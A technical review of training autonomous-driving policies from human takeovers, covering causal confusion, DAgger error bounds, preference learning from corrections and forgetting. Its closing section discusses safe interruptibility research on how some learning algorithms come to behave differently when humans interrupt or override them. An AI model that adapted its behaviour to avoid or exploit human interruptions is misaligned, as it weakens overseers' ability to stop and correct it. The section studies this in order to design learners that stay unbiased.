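Zhou and colleagues tested DRARL on 2,400 frames of normal driving, treating each as if a driver had taken over for no reason. DRARL correctly recognized 92.5% of these as "casual" takeovers, but it could do worse on real ones. Real drivers may well take over needlessly more often in busy traffic, where unusual movements are also more common, so DRARL could wrongly find a cause more often than it did in this test.

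In 179 of the 2,400 frames, the method found a cause where there was none. Counting only road users within 20 metres reduced the number to seven. Most of the false alarms therefore came from people or vehicles behaving unusually but too far away to matter.

False alarms also add up over a recording. If the method judges each frame separately, with a 7.5% chance of a false alarm, a ten-second recording with 20 frames has a 79% chance of at least one (1 − 0.925²⁰). The 20-metre rule reduces that chance to about 6%. Errors in neighboring frames tend to occur together, so the true figures are probably lower, but the distance rule is still essential.

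A more basic limitation is that a policy can drive badly while everyone else behaves normally. If it follows other cars too closely in every traffic jam, those cars still move as predicted, so DRARL discards the takeover. The prediction model learns from the policy's own history, so situations that the policy has often handled badly are among the best represented in its training data. Zhou and colleagues restrict the method to takeovers caused by other road users' unusual behavior. This excludes many real takeovers, such as those caused by navigation problems, which made up more than a third of the logs from Ren and colleagues' production cars.

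### When the driver sees something the sensors miss

Sometimes the driver has a good reason to take over, but the reason is missing from the policy's inputs. Zhou and colleagues simulated this by placing rubbish on the road that the car's perception system overlooked. A second planning program that could detect the rubbish stood in for the driver and stopped the car. In 94.7% of 600 frames, DRARL correctly found no policy-related cause for the takeover.

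This keeps the policy from learning the wrong lesson, since it had no way of knowing about the rubbish. But DRARL produces the same result for the stop at the bakery. If developers discard both takeovers, the perception system will keep missing rubbish. They need a separate check to distinguish a driver's whim from a hazard the car failed to detect.

Road data suggest that such hazards are not rare in dangerous situations. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* includes a review of 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but appeared late, incorrectly or not at all in the system's log. The recordings don't show which component was at fault. The share is probably lower among ordinary takeovers.

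In these cases, a learner could still find the right cause from the camera images, but not from the logged list of objects alone. In a simulator, developers can instead restrict the supervisor to what the policy's camera captures, as *RoG-DAgger* does.

### Corrections that no available explanation fits

A learner may also detect everything in the scene but be unable to represent why it matters. Many robots learn a person's goals by adjusting the weights on a fixed list of features. Suppose a car's list consists of speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and position in the lane, and the driver slows down at a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians. No set of weights on those features can express the driver's reason. The closest fit may be a larger penalty on speed, which would make the car drive too slowly on dry roads.

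Tracking uncertainty doesn't help if the learner only compares the explanations on its list with one another. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot should also estimate whether any of those explanations is good enough. This estimate, called situational confidence, determines how the robot uses the correction. In the experiments, a robot arm with seven joints learned from demonstrations and from people pushing it.

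A common model of human choice shows how such an estimate can work. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β · value of the action)

A high β means the person's behavior follows the assumed goal closely, and β = 0 means the behavior is unrelated to it. Suppose braking scores 1 point lower than keeping the same speed under every explanation on the list. The probability of braking is then 1 / (1 + e^β), which is 5% for β = 3 and 50% for β = 0. If the driver brakes at the puddle, a β near 0 fits best under all of the explanations. This is a sign that the list is missing something, and the learner should change its weights very little.

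However, a driver who brakes at random produces the same low β. The estimate can show that a correction is unexplained, but not whether the driver was careless or had noticed something the learner has no feature for.

The idea is also hard to apply to the large neural networks that now drive cars, because they don't choose from a short list of explanations. Such a network can fit almost any correction using some detail of the image. It might link the braking to the puddle, a gray sky or a particular shop front. The correction then appears well explained even if the network has learned the wrong rule.

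### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a policy that learns to drive from camera images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives alone, nobody presses the brake first, the light stays off, and the car doesn't stop for pedestrians. If the developer covers the dashboard, the same network learns to watch the pedestrian and drives well.

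De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, where the policy fails because it mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard in this example as a hidden confounder, an unrecorded cause of both the braking and the light. Because the hazard is missing from the data, the light is the best remaining predictor of the braking.

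#### Copying one's own last action

The car's own recent behavior can mislead a policy in the same way as the brake light. If the driver brakes once, for three seconds, in a one-minute log with ten steps per second, a policy that repeats the previous action is right in 598 of 600 steps. It is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends, but the start is the step that matters for safety. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem. In the related inertia problem, a policy that knows the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

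Corrections have the same problem. The human's action follows a different action by the policy only at the first step of a takeover. If the human takes over to brake, they were already braking at the previous step from the second step on. A policy that trains on the whole correction therefore gets many examples of how to continue braking but only one of how to start.

Testing policies only against recorded driving can hide the problem and lead a developer to choose the worse policy. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two policies, only one of which received the car's past positions. That policy was better at predicting unseen expert driving. But when it drove by itself, it went about half as far as the other, needed intervention more than twice as often (2.94 times against 1.30 on average) and had almost twice as many collisions.

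Learning a reward function instead of copying actions doesn't remove the risk of causal confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which robots learned a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of movements. Causal confusion occurred in all three tasks, even with many comparisons. Methods that compare driving with and without takeovers, such as the one by Zhu and colleagues, may have the same problem.

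#### Testing which inputs matter

De Haan and colleagues propose the following remedy:

1. Train one network on the expert's data while randomly switching some of its inputs off. Each combination of switches stands for one theory of what causes the expert's actions. With ten inputs there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, theories.
2. Find situations in which the theories lead to different actions.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations. Alternatively, let the different versions act and compare their rewards.
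4. Keep the combination that agrees best with the answers or earns the most reward.

The method needs far fewer questions than DAgger because they only have to distinguish between the theories. But *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* notes that the tests used simplified tasks into which the researchers had deliberately inserted a misleading input. In a real camera image, nobody knows in advance what the separate inputs are. Researchers also can't let the different versions drive on a public road, since some would ignore pedestrians.

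The takeover itself provides some evidence of why the driver acted. If the policy brakes only when the brake light is on, it won't brake for the pedestrian, and the driver has to step in. The log then contains a situation where the light was off and braking was right. If the driver reacted in time, a developer could give this first step of the correction more weight than the rest.

### Whether larger models still do it

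Many recent driving policies are built on vision-language models, which are large neural networks trained on images and text. These models can describe a scene and explain a decision in words before they plan a path. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give little evidence that this makes them more reliable at finding the real cause of a driver's action, although none of the studies described here trained its models on takeovers.

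In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 50,000 samples of human driving. It scored 92.4 out of 100 in a three-second closed-loop test, and a version without camera images scored 92.5. When the model had images but no information about its own motion or route, the score fell to 79.2. The full model was mostly extending its past movement, which is usually right for three seconds on an ordinary road.

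Song and colleagues then mirrored the sideways part of the recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became one to the right. The planned path changed direction too. In every sample they inspected, the model's written reasoning still described the correct maneuver, but the plan contradicted it. More reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem.

They also tested GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, without training it to drive. When they added a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's speed, the end of GPT-4o's planned path moved by 2.55 metres on average, compared with 5.89 metres for the smaller model. Size may have helped, but the path still moved further than the false speed alone would have carried the car.

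#### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Developers can limit a policy's access to information about its own motion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents a network that processes the scene separately from the car's own state, and reports that it depends less on that state as a shortcut. But the policy may find a substitute. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's policy copied its last speed command, and when the developers withheld the command, it relied on the measured speed instead. According to the overview in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), apart from the expensive option of asking an expert during driving, each known form of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work for another form.

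#### Crediting the wrong object

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which parts of a scene influence the car. At a junction, for example, the car moves because the light is green. A pedestrian beside the crossing doesn't affect it yet but soon could, and a car parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four models did worse than guessing, perhaps partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong.

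Training for driving made the answers worse. Four of the driving models could be compared with a general model built on the same language model, and they scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower. On average, the ten driving models also tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes, while the three general models had the opposite tendency. A driving model that learns from a takeover beside a parked van may therefore mistake the van for the cause.

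However, the mirrored-motion test shows that a model's driving can be inconsistent with verbal answers like these. Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's answers and the accuracy of its planned paths.

#### Explanations that mainly teach caution

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, studied decisions directly by training two versions of each of five models on accident videos. One version chose between stopping, slowing down and keeping its speed. The other reasoned about what would have prevented the accident before making the same choice.

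The reasoning made most of the models more cautious. One three-billion-parameter model correctly stopped in 45.7% of the scenes that called for it, up from 21.7%. But its success rate fell from 59.3% to 45.1% in scenes where it should have kept its speed. After further training with reinforcement learning, the version with reasoning still succeeded in only 42.4% of these scenes, compared with 65.8% for the version without it. The effect varied between models, and one of the smallest hardly changed.

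Oh and Lee also covered up objects in the videos. Hiding the object that had caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the relevant object was hidden. The models had learned to stop more often but not to recognize which objects were reasons to stop.

This matters for methods that explain takeovers in words, such as TakeVLA, which adds a short warning to the last second before each takeover. Its higher driving scores could come from recognizing hazards better or from slowing down more in general. Comparing how the policy drives in the same scenes with the hazard covered, and then with an irrelevant object covered, would help distinguish these explanations.

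## Differences between corrected situations and those the car meets alone

Even a skillful correction made for a good reason covers only some of the situations that the car will later meet alone. Suppose the driving policy lets the car drift to the right at 0.25 metres per second. The lane is 3 metres wide and the car 1.5 metres, as in the task that Kelly and colleagues used, so a car in the middle has 0.75 metres of space on each side. After two seconds, the car is 0.5 metres off the middle. The supervising driver takes over, steers back and returns control. The log then looks like this:

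| Position of the car | Who brought it there | Human action in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 m off, moving outward | Policy | None |
| 0.5 m off, moving outward | Policy | First step of the correction |
| 0.5 to 0 m off, moving back | Driver | Rest of the correction |
| More than 0.5 m off | Nobody | None |

When the car drives alone, it may start to drift in the same way. Between 0 and 0.5 metres, the log has no example of steering back from a drift. The driver's steering at 0.3 metres doesn't help much, because the car was already pointing towards the middle and the driver held the wheel almost straight. The first step of the correction shows what to do, but it is a single example. If the policy reacts one second later than the driver did, the car is 0.75 metres off centre with its side on the lane marking. The log has no data from the policy or the driver from that point outwards.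 An earlier takeover would leave a larger gap in the data.

Kelly and colleagues expect the policy to perform worst in risky situations, because experts tend to steer away from them and the training data therefore contains few examples.

The driving after a correction is also unusual, because the driver hands back a stable, well-placed car, which the policy might not have achieved by itself. In a simulated robot task, *RaC* (2025) found that performance improved more with additional data if each trial ended after the correction than if the policy carried on. Long corrections make the mismatch worse, since the human then chooses more of the situations. Huang and colleagues had one person supervise HAIM-DRL in two ways, and the policy succeeded more often after many short takeovers than after a few long ones. HACO's developers had found the same.

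### How errors add up over a drive

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give two bounds on how much such gaps can cost. A drive has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise. J is the expected total cost of a drive, so lower is better. For plain imitation of an expert's recordings,

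J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations from the expert's own driving. T appears twice because the policy can make its first error at any of the T steps, and that error can lead to unfamiliar situations for the rest of the drive.

DAgger also collects the expert's answers in situations that the policy gets into. Its bound grows only linearly with the length of the drive:

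J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε, plus a constant that does not depend on T

Now ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself meets. The recoverability factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from the next step on.

The proof compares drives in which the policy controls the first k steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step adds at most u, and only if it makes an error at that step. The average probability of such an error is ε, so extending the policy's control from no steps to all T steps adds at most uTε.

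For a drive of 60 seconds at ten steps per second, T is 600. With ε = 0.001, the policy makes 0.6 errors per drive on average. The two bounds are

plain imitation: 600² × 0.001 = 360 steps

DAgger: u × 600 × 0.001 = 0.6u steps

If the expert can always bring the car back into its lane within three steps, u is 3 and DAgger's bound is 1.8 steps. The 360 steps are a worst case. A car that errs with probability 0.001 per step and never recovers from its first error would spend about 149 steps outside its lane on average, which is still far more than 1.8.

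### Errors that nobody can repair

DAgger's advantage disappears if the expert can't recover from the car's mistake. Suppose the car steers into a truck beside it, and every remaining step counts as a failure. If this happens early in the drive, u is close to 600 and DAgger's bound is about 0.6 × 600 = 360 steps, the same as for plain imitation. Ross and colleagues point out that u can grow in proportion to T, in which case the linear bound is no improvement.

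Because u describes the worst error, a few dangerous situations can determine the bound even if most errors are harmless. Suppose one error in a hundred is unrepairable and can add 600 steps, while each of the others adds three. Applying the same proof to each kind of error separately gives a limit of 0.6 × (0.01 × 600 + 0.99 × 3) ≈ 5.4 steps, and the unrepairable errors account for two-thirds of it. A careful supervising driver prevents these errors, so the training data contains the least information about the situations that affect the bound most.

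The comparison also assumes the same ε in both bounds, which favors DAgger. Its policy has to match the expert in awkward situations as well as ordinary ones, so its error rate may be higher. If ε were 0.01 and u were 60, DAgger's bound would again be 360.

### DAgger's conditions and voluntary takeovers

DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over to a policy trained on voluntary takeovers, for several reasons.

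DAgger needs the expert's action in every state the car visits, but in HG-DAgger the human driver supplies actions only while in control. If the driver overlooks an error, the log contains no correction for it. The policy can then match every recorded correction and still make frequent errors in the situations it meets alone.

The guarantee also requires the expert's average share of control to approach zero over many rounds. A DAgger developer can plan this reduction in advance. With voluntary takeovers, nothing guarantees it, because the driver decides when to take control and does so mainly when the policy is about to get into trouble.

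In addition, the number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. Kelly and colleagues used five. Even with enough rounds, the guarantee applies only to the best policy from all the rounds, not necessarily the last one, so developers need a reliable way to compare them. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for deep neural networks. DAgger itself has the same limitation when it trains such a network.

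The bounds measure the policy against the expert, so they don't account for the expert's own mistakes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that adding corrections to the dataset helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

### Copying a correction onto predicted states

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), the method by Cai and colleagues that shows the driver the policy's predicted path, tries to fill the gap with situations that the car never reached:

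1. Once a second, the program predicts where the car will go over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating the policy's current action. A dotted line on the screen shows this path.
2. If the path looks dangerous, the human takes over for the next ten steps.
3. At each step of the correction, the program stores the human's action a_h and predicts the next L states that would follow if the policy's action a_n were repeated instead.
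4. It labels a_h as better than a_n in the current state and in each of the L predicted states.
5. The policy learns to copy the human's actions in the states where the human drove, and to prefer a_h to a_n in all the labeled states.

The loss for one labeled state s is

preference loss = −log σ(β · log π(a_h | s) − β · log π(a_n | s))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and β is 0.1 in the experiments. If the policy gives the human's action a probability of 0.1 and its own action 0.5, the loss is 0.78. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.62.

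Suppose the car in the lane-drift example is 0.2 metres off the middle. The dotted line shows it moving out to 0.45 metres over the next second, and the driver takes over at once. With L = 4, the program also labels steering back as the better action at about 0.225, 0.25, 0.275 and 0.3 metres. This gives the policy some guidance for situations the car didn't reach because the driver took over early.

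But the driver's action was meant for a drift of 0.2 metres. Further out, the car needs a stronger correction, and at some point it may have to brake or account for a car in the next lane. Covering the drift all the way to the lane marking would require L = 22, more than the ten steps PPL predicts. At the marking, the driver's gentle steering would probably be the wrong response.

#### Coverage against wrong labels

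Cai and colleagues derive a bound that contains both effects. In simplified form, the difference in expected reward between the human and the learned policy is at most proportional to

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

This ε is an optimization error, which measures how much worse the learned policy fits the preference labels than the human's way of driving would. δ_dist measures how much the distribution of states in the preference data differs from that of the states the policy visits when it drives alone, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. δ_pref measures, on the same scale, how much the copied pairs of actions differ from those the human and the policy would choose in the predicted states. A larger L reduces δ_dist because the data covers more of the policy's likely future, but it increases δ_pref because the copied actions fit less and less well.

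The full formula includes a factor U, the largest difference in Q-value between any two actions in the same state. U plays a similar role to u, so this bound is also weak when one wrong action can cause a crash.

The formula explains the trade-off, but a developer can't use it to choose L. At the experiments' setting of β = 0.1, even with ε = 0, the bound is useless once δ_pref exceeds about 0.07, because it then allows a larger difference between the human and the policy than the definition of U permits. Copied steering angles could easily exceed this level.

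In experiments in the MetaDrive simulator, the policy's success rate rose as L increased from 2 steps to 4 (0.4 seconds), then leveled off and eventually fell. Only the number of copies changed, so the decline at higher values directly measures the effect of over-generalizing from a correction. The best value depends on the task, and Cai and colleagues used L = 6 for a robot arm that had to place a metal ring over a peg.

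How the learner uses the copies matters even more. In tests where a program acted as the supervisor, a policy that cloned only the actual corrections succeeded in 42% of episodes. Success fell to 36% when the policy instead cloned the supervisor's actions in the labeled states, including the predicted ones. The complete method reached 81%. A preference label only has to make steering back more likely than continuing to drift, so it can be right even when the exact steering angle is wrong.

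#### Results with a human supervisor

Cai and colleagues also compared PPL with other methods under human supervision. Each interactive method had 10,000 steps of driving in MetaDrive, or about 17 minutes at ten steps per second:

| Method | Steps driven by the human | Test success | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| PVP | 4,900 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
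| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| HACO | 6,300 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Human driver | – | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Thrifty-DAgger and Ensemble-DAgger hand control to the human when the policy is uncertain, instead of relying on the human to notice a problem. Intervention Weighted Regression, described below, gives extra weight to corrections.

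PPL's lead over PVP is large compared with the variation between runs (0.07 for PPL and 0.08 for PVP). PPL also needed the least human driving. But the training was short, so the table mainly shows how quickly each method learns. In the original studies, HACO and PVP both exceeded 80%, but with three to four times as many steps. The table doesn't show whether PPL would still be ahead after that much training.

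The choice of methods also affects the comparison. Some of PPL's developers also worked on HACO and PVP, two of the methods it was compared with. The comparison leaves out HG-DAgger and RLIF. Expert Intervention Learning was at a disadvantage because its original version chose from a fixed set of actions, while MetaDrive uses continuous steering and acceleration.

Cai and colleagues assume that the human always knows the best correction and performs it accurately, though they acknowledge that real people don't. If a driver steers the wrong way, PPL with L = 4 labels this action as the better one in five states instead of one. The method did work with an imperfect supervisor, a program that succeeded in 83% of episodes. The policy trained with it reached 80% after only 6,000 steps. The experiments didn't vary the quality of the corrections, so they don't show how quickly performance falls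 when a supervisor makes more mistakes.

### Recovering when nothing is wrong

A policy can also apply corrections in situations that don't call for them. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this on a real robot arm in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. In one condition, the operator watched the arm and stepped in when an error occurred or seemed likely. In the other, a headset showed the arm's planned path, so the operator could step in earlier.

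They then trained policies to copy the corrections and counted unneeded recovery motions, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong, in 120 successful attempts for each condition. Policies trained on corrections without the preview made 214 such motions, or 1.8 per attempt. With the preview, the total was 21. A driving policy with the same fault would swerve or brake on an empty road, much as the HACO policies yielded unnecessarily at intersections.

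Unneeded recoveries tended to be more frequent when corrections made up a larger share of the training data. However, the researchers lowered this share by adding ordinary demonstrations, so the policies trained with a smaller share of corrections also had more data overall.

Seeing the plan in advance did not always improve the success rate. Jiang and colleagues compared copying with a form of preference training that doesn't have to guess what a human would do in a predicted state. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps planning from the arm's real position, and the learner compares each rejected plan with the arm's actual movement over the same 1.5 seconds. These are the average success rates over four tasks, with 25 test attempts per task:

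| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference training | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The mixture worked best for copying. One plausible reason is that early corrections show how to do the task smoothly, while later ones show how to recover. The same mixture gave by far the worst result with preference training, so a developer can't judge a set of corrections without knowing how the learner will use it.

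### Giving corrections more weight

Corrections are usually rare, so learners often give them extra weight. Intervention Weighted Regression, developed by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, keeps the human's steps and the policy's own steps in separate datasets. It draws the same number of steps from each and trains the policy to copy both. If the log contains 30 human steps and 570 policy steps, each human step counts 19 times as much as a policy step. PVP and its successor PVP4Real, by Peng and colleagues, use the same equal sampling.

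This helped with a simulated robot arm that had to thread a rod through a ring. Mandlekar and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on the same data, which one operator had collected using HG-DAgger:

- A policy trained only on the corrections succeeded in 75% of attempts.
- Adding the policy's own steps at their natural frequency raised this to 80%.
- Equal sampling raised it to 87%.

They argue that a policy trained only on corrections can change too much between rounds and start making new mistakes. Also training on the policy's own steps keeps it close to its previous behavior. Giving the corrections extra weight then helps because people tend to take over at the most difficult part of the task, where small errors cause failure.

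That argument is weaker for cars. Mandlekar and colleagues note that many different steering actions keep a car on the road, whereas inserting a rod requires a precise sequence. Many takeovers on public roads are also unrelated to difficult driving, and equal sampling gives a takeover for a routine stop the same extra weight as one in an emergency. In Cai and colleagues' driving comparison, Intervention Weighted Regression succeeded in only 23% of episodes, although short training may partly explain this.

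A simple calculation shows the risk. Suppose 200 steps in the log show the car beside a parked van. In 20 of them, the driver brakes, and in the other 180, the policy drives on. If the policy can't tell these situations apart and copies the log as it is, it brakes with a probability of 10%. If each human step counts 19 times as much, the probability rises to

(20 × 19) / (20 × 19 + 180) ≈ 68%

The weight also grows as takeovers become rarer. If the human's share of the stored steps falls from 37% to 5%, the weight of each human step rises from 1.7 to 19. The policy may be driving better by then, but each remaining correction, including any mistaken one, influences it far more.

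With equal sampling, the policy can also learn to copy the errors that led to the takeover. The policy's own dataset includes the seconds before the driver stepped in, so in the lane drift case, the learner would treat 20 steps of drifting as good driving.

The content of the corrections also changes over time. On long robot tasks, *I3L* (2026) found that corrections in later rounds concentrated on the parts that were still difficult for the policy. This helps to fix those parts but makes the corrections less representative of the whole task. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that operators who decide when to hand back control may keep it too long, so some of the extra weight goes to situations the policy already handles. In its robot tests, returning control automatically led to higher average success than manual switching.

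### Forgetting ordinary driving

Retraining a policy mainly on unusual situations may make it worse at ordinary ones. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this risk with two planners, driving policies that receive a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. They updated each planner on seven groups of recorded human driving, one after another. The data contained no takeovers, but each update used a narrow selection of scenes, as an update based on takeovers might.

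In closed-loop tests, Diffusion Planner scored 0.82 out of 1 before the updates. After small networks added to it were trained on the seven groups in turn, it scored 0.32 and failed 28 of the 48 test scenes, out of 56, that it had originally passed. When training also included 512 samples saved from each completed group, it scored 0.83 and failed only one scene that it had originally passed.

The order of the groups had a large effect on the score. The score was lowest after the last group, labeled "stationary". When this group came first, the final score was 0.78 even without stored samples. This shows that a single badly timed update can undo much of what a planner has learned. It doesn't prove that learning to stand still caused the drop, because the labels describe the groups only loosely.

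Stored samples helped the other planner, PlanTF, less. Its score fell from 0.53 to 0.38 without them and to 0.45 with them. On average, PlanTF got worse even in the type of scene it had just trained on, so forgetting was not the only problem. None of the main training methods measurably improved either planner in closed-loop tests.

Comparing the planners with recordings would have hidden some of the damage. In six of 12 runs, PlanTF's planned paths were closer to the human driving after the updates than before, but its closed-loop score was lower in all 12.

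Developers who train on takeovers often mix in other data to prevent forgetting. Gao and colleagues draw 20% of their training samples from takeovers and the seconds before them, and 80% from the original training data. Kelly and colleagues keep the initial recordings of human driving in the dataset through every round. *DTCCL* (2025), a more elaborate method for buses, updates the planner to help it distinguish safe from unsafe behavior. It improved overall planning performance by 48.6% compared with direct retraining, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of reduced forgetting.

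The road data from Ren and colleagues contains a lot of ordinary driving, because each log covers a full minute around the takeover. They also leave most of the network unchanged during retraining. Both choices should limit forgetting, but their closed-loop test can't confirm this because all its scenes come from takeovers. A policy could improve in the test while getting worse on roads where no one had needed to take over.

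## How overrides during training change the learned policy

A supervising driver prevents some of the consequences of the policy's mistakes, so the policy can't learn from them. If the driver steers the car back every time it drifts, the training data never includes what would have happened otherwise. The car can then do well throughout training and fail once it drives without supervision.

### Safe interruptibility

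*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines which learning algorithms stay unbiased when humans intervene. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human switches the robot off and carries it inside. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to go out.

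A learner is safely interruptible if interruptions cause no such bias in the long run. Its policy has to become as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions:

V(best uninterrupted policy) − V(learned policy) → 0

V is the expected discounted reward from the situations the learner reaches during training, assuming nobody interrupts it again. Developers need this property if the car will later drive without a supervisor.

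Whether a learner has it depends on how it updates its Q-values. Two common rules differ only in the last term:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · Q(s′, a′))

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions a′ possible in the next state. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the robot carries out next, even if a human chose it.

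In the warehouse, half of the trips end with the robot being switched off. Sarsa averages over these shutdowns and values a trip at 0.5. Q-learning uses the better of the two next actions, carrying a box, and values the trip at 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Their variant, Safe Sarsa, fixes this with a small change. It draws a′ from the learner's own policy instead of using the executed action.

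### The policy's choice and the executed action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to overrides of any kind. The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

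P_A(a | π, s)

In this model, the car's policy π is called the virtual policy, and the empirical policy is the probability that the car actually executes action a in state s when its policy is π. For a supervised car, the empirical policy is the mixture of human and policy driving that Cai and colleagues write as π_b. The model also covers hardware faults, such as a steering motor that turns less than the policy commands.

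In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual learning objectives all lead to a best policy. With overrides, they can lead to different ones:

| Objective | Typical algorithm | Next action used in the update | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | None | Best while the overrides continue |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The one with the highest Q-value | Best without overrides |
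| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | The policy's own choice | Best without overrides |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The executed one | Allows for later overrides but not for one at the current step |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favor those with the highest total reward, so they optimize the reward that the policy and the supervisor earn together. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. The equations for the empirical policy value sometimes have no solution, in which case the convergence proof doesn't apply.

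How overrides change the learned policy depends on how the learner accounts for future actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to off-policy and on-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't predict the outcome. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but converges to the same result as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy but produce different results. By the same logic, using a replay buffer doesn't prevent overrides from affecting the policy if the learner takes the human's recorded action as the next action, a′.

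The experiments matched the theory. In a small task with a simulated supervisor, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned the policy that would have been best without supervision in all 100 training runs. They received less reward during training because the supervisor kept stepping in. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies adapted to the supervision and received more.

Langlois and Everitt also used two tasks from Leike and colleagues, in which an agent moves across a small grid. One task included interruptions, and in the other the agent could do something that made its later moves partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored both effects, while the other two algorithms took both into account. A designer would want the agent to ignore the interruptions but avoid impairing itself, and none of the four algorithms did both. Similarly, a driving policy should disregard a supervisor's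 temporary help but allow for worn brakes. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the designer can get both behaviors by recording the impairment as part of the environment instead of as an override.

### An edge lane that looks safe

These guarantees don't protect a car from a danger that the supervisor always prevents. In an example with invented numbers, a car can earn 10 points per trip by using the edge lane of a road. On one trip in ten, it drifts towards the edge. It then loses 1,000 points if it holds its course and 1 point if it steers back. There is no discounting, all Q-values start at 0, and the supervising driver always steers back in time.

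During training, the lane earns 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 9.9 points on average. The learner ends up with these values:

| Action | Learned value | True value for the car alone |
|---|---|---|
| Steer back after a drift | −1 | −1 |
| Hold course after a drift | 0 | −1,000 |
| Take the edge lane, learned with Sarsa | 9.9 | −90 |
| Take the edge lane, learned with Q-learning | 10 | −90 |

The car has never held its course after a drift, so its estimated value for doing so is still 0, which is higher than the −1 for steering back. When the car drives alone, it therefore holds its course, and the lane's true value is 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −90. Q-learning overestimates the lane's value slightly more than Sarsa does because it uses the highest action value, which here is the untried action's 0.

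A car that had learned to steer back by itself would score 9.9 points in that lane, compared with 8 in a middle lane, so the choice of lane isn't the mistake. The learner just doesn't know what happens if it holds course, because the supervisor's overrides keep it from finding out.

The theorem for Q-learning excludes this case because it assumes that the learner tries every action in every state repeatedly, which on a road means crashing. In the example, a single crash would be enough, because with a learning rate of 0.1 it would lower the value of holding course from 0 to −100. But a real car would need such experience in a vast number of situations.

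Random exploration doesn't help, because the driver overrides dangerous random actions too. Langlois and Everitt point out that the usual exploration method, which mostly takes the best-rated action and occasionally a random one, no longer guarantees that the learner tries everything.

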